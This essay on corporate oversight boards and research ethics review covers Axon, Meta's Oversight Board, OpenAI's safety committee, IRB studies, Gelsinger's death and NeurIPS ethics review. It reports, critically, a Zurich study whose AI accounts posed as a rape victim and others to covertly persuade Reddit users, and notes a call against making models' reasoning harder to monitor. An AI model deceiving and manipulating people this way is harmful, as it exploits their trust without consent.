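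The halt was temporary. By April 2023 Axon was again describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as something to explore, and in July it bought a Belgian company that makes drones for the military and police. It told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the concept. A new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president, replaced the old board. The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website.

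The agreement on face recognition lasted longer. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. About 50 officers took part and weren't told of matches during their shifts. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that Alberta's privacy regulator warned it had not approved the trial, and that the police replied they only needed to submit an assessment.

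The 2019 advice left room to reconsider if the technology improved, and Smith says it has become significantly more accurate, so Axon didn't exactly break its word. But the board that would have checked his claim no longer existed. Friedman wants Axon to publish its evaluations and thinks the company is moving ahead without enough outside testing.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, tried to avoid the weaknesses of an ordinary advisory board when it created its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that pays the Board, and added $150 million in 2022, so it can't stop members' pay when it dislikes a ruling. It chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose other members. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and Board member, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the Board has 20 members and judges Meta's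 decisions about what people may post against the company's own rules and international human rights law.

Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether a particular post should stay up or come down, unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations on policy changes.

A 2023 case shows the difference between the Board's orders and its recommendations. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had posted a video threatening his opponents with violence, and Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. The ruling dealt with one speech, but a suspension would have affected a government's main means of reaching voters and had greater consequences for Meta's business in Cambodia.

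The Board has made hundreds of recommendations, and by the Board's own count, Meta has agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of them (Engadget, *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*). This is impressive for advice that Meta can refuse, but a clearer sentence in a rulebook counts the same as a major reform. The Board may also avoid recommending things it expects Meta to reject.

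Meta's Oversight Board hears very few cases. In 2023 it issued just over 50 decisions from about 400,000 appeals, and its decisions can still take months. The small caseload matters less if each ruling guides how Meta treats similar posts, much as a court's ruling guides later cases, but Meta largely decides how far to extend each ruling.

Meta also controls much of what the Board sees. When the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. Later that year, journalists revealed that a programme giving special treatment to prominent users' posts covered millions of people, although Facebook had told the Board that it affected only a small number of decisions. The Board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Through this publicity, it obtained documents that it had not been able to get through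 its formal powers, and it wrote a long critical report on the programme.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech without asking for the Board's input. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and others then called on the whole Board to resign, saying that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". The Board carried on, and its members could reasonably answer that resigning would give up the binding rulings, which still help some users. But staying also lets Meta point to a functioning board while making its most important decisions without it.

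### The Board's advice to AI companies

The Oversight Board now wants AI companies to accept outside oversight too. On 1 October 2026 it published an open letter to them, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter called for oversight bodies that have diverse members, are independent of the companies they oversee, and don't work in isolation.

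Members have made similar arguments under their own names. Suzanne Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience at the Board to discuss what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He also told them to ignore him if he begged to be freed, which companies find hard to copy. Evelyn Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by Just Security on 22 October, argues that evaluations of frontier AI need much more work to be effective and transparent. *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, by Yoshino and his colleague Ronaldo Lemos in Tech Policy Press, argues that oversight bodies should publish their decisions, how they reached them and how the company responded.

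Publishing decisions is good advice, and the Board follows it better than most review bodies. But the Board has an interest in AI companies taking it as a model. Meta's support has been dwindling, some AI companies have privately signalled they would be open to working with the Board, and new clients could bring it money and credibility. In July 2026 the Board reported that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes this as part of an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. The Board needs Meta's agreement to work for other companies, which somewhat weakens its claim to independence, and *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (AInauten) reports that Meta has so far declined to move forward with allowing it.

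The board's design also suits AI safety less well than social media. Meta can restore a post months later without losing much, and it handles millions of similar posts, so rulings on a few can guide the rest. A company can't take back an AI model after making it available for anyone to download. An AI board with the same powers might be able to order a company to correct a single dangerous answer from a chatbot for people with depression, but it could only recommend withdrawing the chatbot.

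### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. Management briefs the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee began in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

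OpenAI's committee can stop releases, a stronger power than any of the outside boards had, but it is much less external. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board. The fourth, Kolter, could attend that board's meetings only as an observer. Directors who serve on both boards know the company well and can act quickly. But they also share responsibility for its commercial success, and if they stopped a release, they would in effect be overruling a plan they had helped to oversee.

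Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well the committee works, so the public can't give it credit even if it does a good job. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever held up a release. An essay in Just Security points out that the committee's decisions are not public and that it didn't prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. That is weak evidence of failure, since the committee may have asked for safeguards, concluded that the features would do more good than harm, or regarded them as outside its job.

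In October 2026, the three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired wrote to the committee, among others, because it oversaw safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed the rules, as they understood them, when working with outsiders. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, to avoid making its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. The letter gives only their side. It isn't public whether the committee influenced the evaluator pilots that OpenAI announced the following month.

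OpenAI's history also shows that legal power can be hard to use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a particular model, and the directors explained their decision badly. Still, a committee that wants to stop an important launch will know what happened when these directors used their full authority.

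### Which promises held

| Body | Point of conflict | What the company had promised | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Whether Alphabet could override commitments | Access and freedom to publish | Moved the work to Google and ended the panel |
| Google's council | Its own membership | To seek advice | Cancelled it before it met |
| Axon's board | Taser drones | To consult the board | Announced them first, paused, then resumed exploring them |
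| Meta's Oversight Board | Hun Sen's video | To obey the ruling | Removed it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Hun Sen's accounts | To respond to advice | Refused to suspend them |
| OpenAI's committee | Not public | To accept delays to releases | Not public |

The only promise a company clearly kept through a conflict was Meta's promise to obey rulings on individual posts. Meta had agreed to it in advance, the rulings are public, and anyone can check whether a post is still there. Complying with each ruling is also a very small burden for Meta. Companies had promised less about larger decisions, so these cases can't show whether a company would keep a binding promise that required a major sacrifice.

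The resignations had some effect at Axon, which paused its drone plan and, as of 2023, had not sold any of the drones. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the wider outcry, since some shareholders also objected to Smith's announcement. But members can resign only once, and the nine who left lost their early view of Axon's products and were replaced by a tamer council. The former members kept some influence by publishing a detailed report on the drones in January 2023, which was possible because Axon hadn't required them to stay silent.

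Publicity worked best when the company could easily fix the problem. It led DeepMind to talk to patients and Facebook to give its Board more information. It also led Google to dissolve its council, which suggests that public pressure can end a board more easily than it can make a company obey one.

Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine members who left Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" for ethics. OpenAI's committee has something like that backstop, because in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. They also required directors to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding on safety. OpenAI therefore can't abolish the committee as easily as Google cancelled its council. But the attorneys general would still have to learn that the committee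 had been ignored or had never objected, and its secrecy makes that hard.

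## Does review prevent harm? The record of research ethics committees

Academics have studied research ethics committees for decades, but very few have tried to find out whether review makes research participants safer. These committees should be easier to judge than OpenAI's safety committee, whose decisions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever prevented harm. American institutions have needed ethics committees since 1974 to get federal health research grants, and about 2,300 now operate in the United States.

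### What researchers have measured

In a 2011 systematic review, the bioethicists Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found 43 empirical studies of American IRBs. Many reported that boards interpreted the same federal rules differently, made inconsistent decisions or worked inefficiently. None evaluated how effective the boards were.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* looked beyond the United States, but none of the 198 papers it covered, published up to early 2014, reported a controlled trial of ethics review. Surveys were the most common method, used in 92 papers. Of these, 63 surveyed committee members and only four surveyed research participants. Sixteen papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined those terms precisely enough to measure them. In 2023, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged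 and participatory research* still found little or no published data on the outcomes of board reviews.

Ethics review sometimes hinders this research. One team wanted to follow approved studies over the long term but had difficulty getting ethical approval, because the scientists running those studies hadn't consented to anyone reading their applications.

### One application, many verdicts

Researchers know much more about how consistent committees' decisions are. In England, the Health Research Authority oversees 67 committees and sometimes sends the same application to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. It also analysed a third case, in which doctors submitted a trial to 12 committees without revealing that they were studying the committees as well.

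| | Chinese herbs for urinary infections | Sleep boxes for newborns | Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Approved at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wanted changes or answers first | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Refused at once | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Topics that at least half the committees discussed | 8 of 130 | 14 of 87 | 7 |
| Average share of a committee's topics that were among these | 23% | 35% | 32% |

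After the doctors replied to the ten committees that wanted answers about the transfusion trial, eight approved it and two refused, bringing the final count to nine approvals and three refusals. Two committees picked at random from the 12 would have disagreed about 41% of the time.

All three refusals concerned opt-out consent, under which babies join the trial unless their parents object. Two of the committees seemed to think opt-out consent was wrong for any randomised trial. This is a moral disagreement, and SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, argues that such disagreements are inevitable. Boards have to balance respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and reasonable boards can weigh these differently and reach opposite verdicts.

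That defence is weaker for the herbal trial. Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some committees had refused it while others only asked for changes. Most topics that few committees raised were administrative, such as the wording of information sheets. This inconsistency annoys researchers but probably doesn't endanger anyone. The committees in the herbal and sleep-box exercises also couldn't question the researchers, which may have made them harsher than usual.

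The time review boards take varies even more than their decisions. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes how boards handled an observational study of brain injuries, in which doctors observed patients without assigning them a treatment. Approval took one day in some places and nearly a year in others, and some boards didn't regard the study as observational.

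*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a US study whose nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages of material to satisfy their boards. The study's essential procedures never changed substantially, and the researchers saw no effect on the protection of participants. No participant was harmed, but the study was so low-risk that probably none would have been without review. The case is therefore good evidence that review can be burdensome, but it reveals little about the benefits, which one would expect to find mainly in dangerous studies.

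### Why the easy measures mislead

An approval rate is a poor measure of how well a review board protects people. Suppose researchers at each of two universities think of 100 studies, 20 of them dangerous. At the first university, the board has such a strict reputation that researchers abandon 18 of the dangerous studies before applying. The board rejects the other two and approves 80 of 82 applications. At the second university, researchers submit all 100 studies, and the board rejects two dangerous ones and approves the other 98. Both boards approve about 98% of applications, but the first university runs no dangerous studies and the second runs 18.

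Speed is just as ambiguous, since a board that decides in three days may be efficient or careless. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, separates a board's administration from its decisions and argues that average turnaround times can help judge only the administration. He prefers the full range of times even for that, because it would show whether a board takes longer over complex studies.

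Government inspectors mostly check paperwork. The FDA has a 59-page manual for inspecting IRBs, but according to SACHRP, the agency's inspectors tend to report problems such as missing minutes, too few members at a meeting or an incomplete consent form. They are unlikely to report that a board approved a study whose risks outweighed its benefits.

Boards themselves seem to have similar priorities. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews didn't address how to reduce it. Some members may have considered these questions while reading and seen nothing to discuss,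 but that seems unlikely to explain so many omissions.

There are better ways to measure a board's work. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) told the health department to consider several of them:

- Mock applications. Researchers could send boards invented studies and count how many of the flawed and sound ones each board passed, which are the two pass rates that determine what a verdict is worth. But a board that recognised a mock application might review it more carefully than usual.
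- Peer audits. Experienced members of other boards could observe meetings and examine decisions. They would notice a board that never discussed risk, though they might share its other blind spots.
- Surveys of participants. People in a study can report whether they understood what they were agreeing to. Most know little about the board, however, and can't tell what it saved them from.

SACHRP also suggested asking whether a board is reasonable. A reasonable board would give reasons for its decisions, explain any departure from earlier ones and consult the communities a study affects. SACHRP admitted that much of this would be hard to measure. It also warned that boards might focus on whatever the government measured and neglect the rest, as schools do when they teach to a test.

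The health department then consulted experts, including at a public meeting in October 2024 about four possible approaches, but didn't adopt any new measure. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented because the department had examined the options.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

A board could score well on all these measures and still miss a danger that appears only after a study starts. Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Without a liver transplant, only about half of those born with the disorder live to age five, according to Steinbrook, but Gelsinger controlled his with diet and drugs. In 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial was designed to find a safe dose, so he had little to gain from it. Doctors gave him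 a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene, and he died four days later.

The approved plan contained sensible precautions. The team would raise the dose in steps and treat two women at each dose before a man, because the disorder affects women less severely. The consent form told volunteers that the team would discuss each group's results with the FDA before moving to the next dose.

By the time Gelsinger was treated as the 18th patient, the team had departed from the plan. After two earlier patients had significant reactions, the researchers took two months to send the FDA the data and raised the dose without consulting the agency, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999). The consent form the board had approved was therefore no longer accurate. Seachrist reported that the team had also failed to tell the FDA about some serious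 reactions that would have led it to halt the trial. Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose, when he should have been the third at the earliest, and his ammonia level shortly before treatment was above the trial's limit.

According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the university's gene therapy institute replied that he had been within the limit when he enrolled, that his ammonia level didn't cause his death, and that nobody could have foreseen it. If the institute was right about the ammonia, a stricter check on the day might not have saved him. Prompt reports of the earlier reactions probably would have saved him, because they would have put the trial on hold.

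The problem went well beyond Pennsylvania. According to the history of science magazine Distillations, 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments died or fell ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers reported only 39 of these cases as promptly as the rules required. Many people who join such experiments are already gravely ill, so the therapy may have harmed far fewer than 691, but reviewers can't investigate cases that aren't reported to them.

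The FDA suspended the institute's human research in January 2000, and the agencies tightened their monitoring of trials. The university later paid the government $514,000 to settle the case. A data monitoring committee might have noticed the run of bad reactions, but small early trials like Gelsinger's often lack one. The ethics boards for these trials depend on the researchers to report problems. An AI evaluator who reviews a model before its release and then relies on the developer to disclose incidents has the same weakness.

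### The case that review works anyway

Defenders of ethics boards point out that cases like Gelsinger's are now rare. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* treats his death as one of a few exceptions to the relative safety of research since Henry Beecher's 1966 article. SACHRP also thinks that older abuses, such as enrolling people without their consent or exploiting vulnerable people because they were convenient, have stopped or at least become less common.

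It is much less certain that boards deserve the credit. Researchers now get better training in ethics, and medicine and research are more open than they were. Researchers may also behave better because they fear the courts and the press, which exposed the Tuskegee study.

The best argument for review may be deterrence. A scientist who has to describe a plan to a board in writing, and expects awkward questions, may drop the worst part or never propose the study. This is plausible, and the effect could be larger than the effect of all the boards' rejections, but abandoned ideas leave no record, so nobody can count them.

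Measuring how much harm review prevents would require a comparison group of similar studies that weren't reviewed, and no good one exists. US rules cover nearly all federally funded research on people and most drug trials. The studies they leave out differ in their funding, their subjects and usually their risks. A comparison with the years before 1974 couldn't separate the effect of boards from everything else that has changed since, and there are no reliable counts of harm for either period. In *Managing What You Can't Measure* (2020), Rosenfeld notes that no system records how often research harms people, and that even with such records it would be hard to tell which harms a board should have prevented.

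A randomised trial of ethics review would face ethical objections, because some volunteers would have to enter possibly dangerous studies that no board had examined. It would also have to be very large. Suppose that, without review, one volunteer in 10,000 suffers a serious harm that a board could in principle prevent, and that review prevents half of these harms. A trial would need about 470,000 volunteers in each group, with and without review, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because volunteers in the same study face the same dangers.

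Even that trial would miss deterrence if it randomly assigned proposals after researchers had submitted them, because researchers who expected review might already have dropped their worst ideas. To measure deterrence, someone would have to tell entire universities in advance that they would be exempt from review for several years, and then see what their scientists proposed.

Smaller experiments are more realistic. A country could randomly assign low-risk studies to review by a full board or by a single reviewer, then compare what participants understood, how long approval took and how often anything went wrong. That would help show which parts of review are worth keeping, though it wouldn't show whether the whole system prevents disasters.

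Even without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that boards prevent some gross abuses. Anyone who wanted to repeat the Tuskegee study would have to tell a board in writing that they planned to withhold penicillin from sick men, or lie to it. There is much less reason to think that a board protects anyone when it rewrites a consent form that another board has already approved.

### Two experiments on people online

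Boards can deter only the researchers who have to apply to them. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The results appeared in *PNAS* in June 2014. Two of the three authors had done the work with Facebook while at Cornell University.

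The researchers hadn't asked users for consent and relied instead on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. Cornell's IRB had decided it had no role, because Facebook ran the experiment and Cornell's researchers worked only with the results. *PNAS* later published an expression of concern about consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules. Cornell and Facebook could therefore each say the rules didn't require a review. The average effect was tiny, so the experiment probably did little harm to most people. But it included hundreds of thousands of users, and nobody had screened out those with depression, which an ethics board might well have required.

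An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed an experiment on unsuspecting internet users and anticipated the main objections to it. To test how well AI could change people's minds, researchers used AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted the comments' "deltas", which are symbols that users award to comments that change their view.

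For some comments, a second AI model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the argument could be tailored to that person. One account posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

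As Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. They did neither, and the university said that the committee's assessments were only recommendations. The moderators said that the team had switched from arguments based on values, which the committee had reviewed, to personalised ones without consulting it again. If so, the committee, like Gelsinger's board, had reviewed a study that was not quite the one that took place.

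The researchers replied that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. They argued that people who know they are in an experiment don't behave like the targets of real manipulators, and that real manipulators won't ask for consent. A member of the team had also checked the AI's comments for harmful content. The scientific argument is good, but it applies to almost any deceptive study, so it isn't enough to show that a particular one is acceptable. The moderators said they would have refused permission, so following the committee's advice would probably have kept the experiment off their forum.

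The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). These positions are compatible because a committee can attach advice to an approval. But if the approval doesn't depend on the advice, researchers can ignore the advice and keep the approval. The researchers decided not to publish their results. The committee planned a stricter process that would include contacting online communities before experiments on them, as Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) and Ho reported.

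### Research on data and models

Much AI research involves no experiments on people. US rules define a human subject as a living person whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they obtain. A scientist who trains a face recognition system on photographs that anyone can download may therefore need no approval, even though the people in the photographs never agreed to this use. An IRB also wouldn't normally review a test of a chatbot for people with depression if software played the part of suicidal users. It would get involved only when researchers wanted to try the chatbot on patients.

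Medicine has a similar gap. Chodos and Lee (2015), in *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers*, discuss studies of hospitals and clinics. These studies have no individual human subjects, but they could hurt the institutions and their employees if their names became public. Federal rules don't specify what review, if any, this research needs, so boards treat similar studies differently.

AI researchers have tried to fill part of the gap by reviewing the ethics of papers submitted for publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020 and also required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Technical reviewers can flag a paper for ethics reviewers to examine. By this stage the authors have usually collected their data and trained their model. The conference can demand changes or refuse to publish, but it cannot prevent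 harm that the research has already caused.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually frank account of the process's second year. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight others on condition that the authors dealt with the concerns, which all eight did. The organisers wanted to make authors think rather than police them, so the single rejection doesn't mean the process failed. Some authors improved their papers substantially, but overall authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews.

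The flags were very unreliable. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not purely random, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended mostly on who read it.

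The ethics specialists often disagreed as well. When two of them reviewed the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others had failed to flag papers that used image datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Late in the process, the organisers found some of these papers by searching the submissions for the datasets' names.

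The following year, reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main part of the conference, but 103 of them had no apparent ethical issue, according to NeurIPS (2022). The organisers again searched for keywords such as "surveillance" to find papers that reviewers had missed. A keyword search is crude, but it applies the same test to every paper, whereas the human reviewers were clearly inconsistent.

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in 2023, and the share of all submissions that reviewers flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77% (NeurIPS 2023). Authors may have taken more care because of the code, or reviewers may have become less watchful. We can't tell which from the rate, just as we can't tell from an IRB's approval rate whether the IRB deters bad proposals.

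Under the rules in NeurIPS (2024), ethics reviews become public only if the authors agree, whereas all the main reviews are public. The rule protects authors from mistaken public accusations. Some accusations would be mistaken, given how often the reviewers disagreed in 2021. But outsiders who want to check the quality of the ethics reviews can read only those the authors chose to release, which are probably the milder ones.
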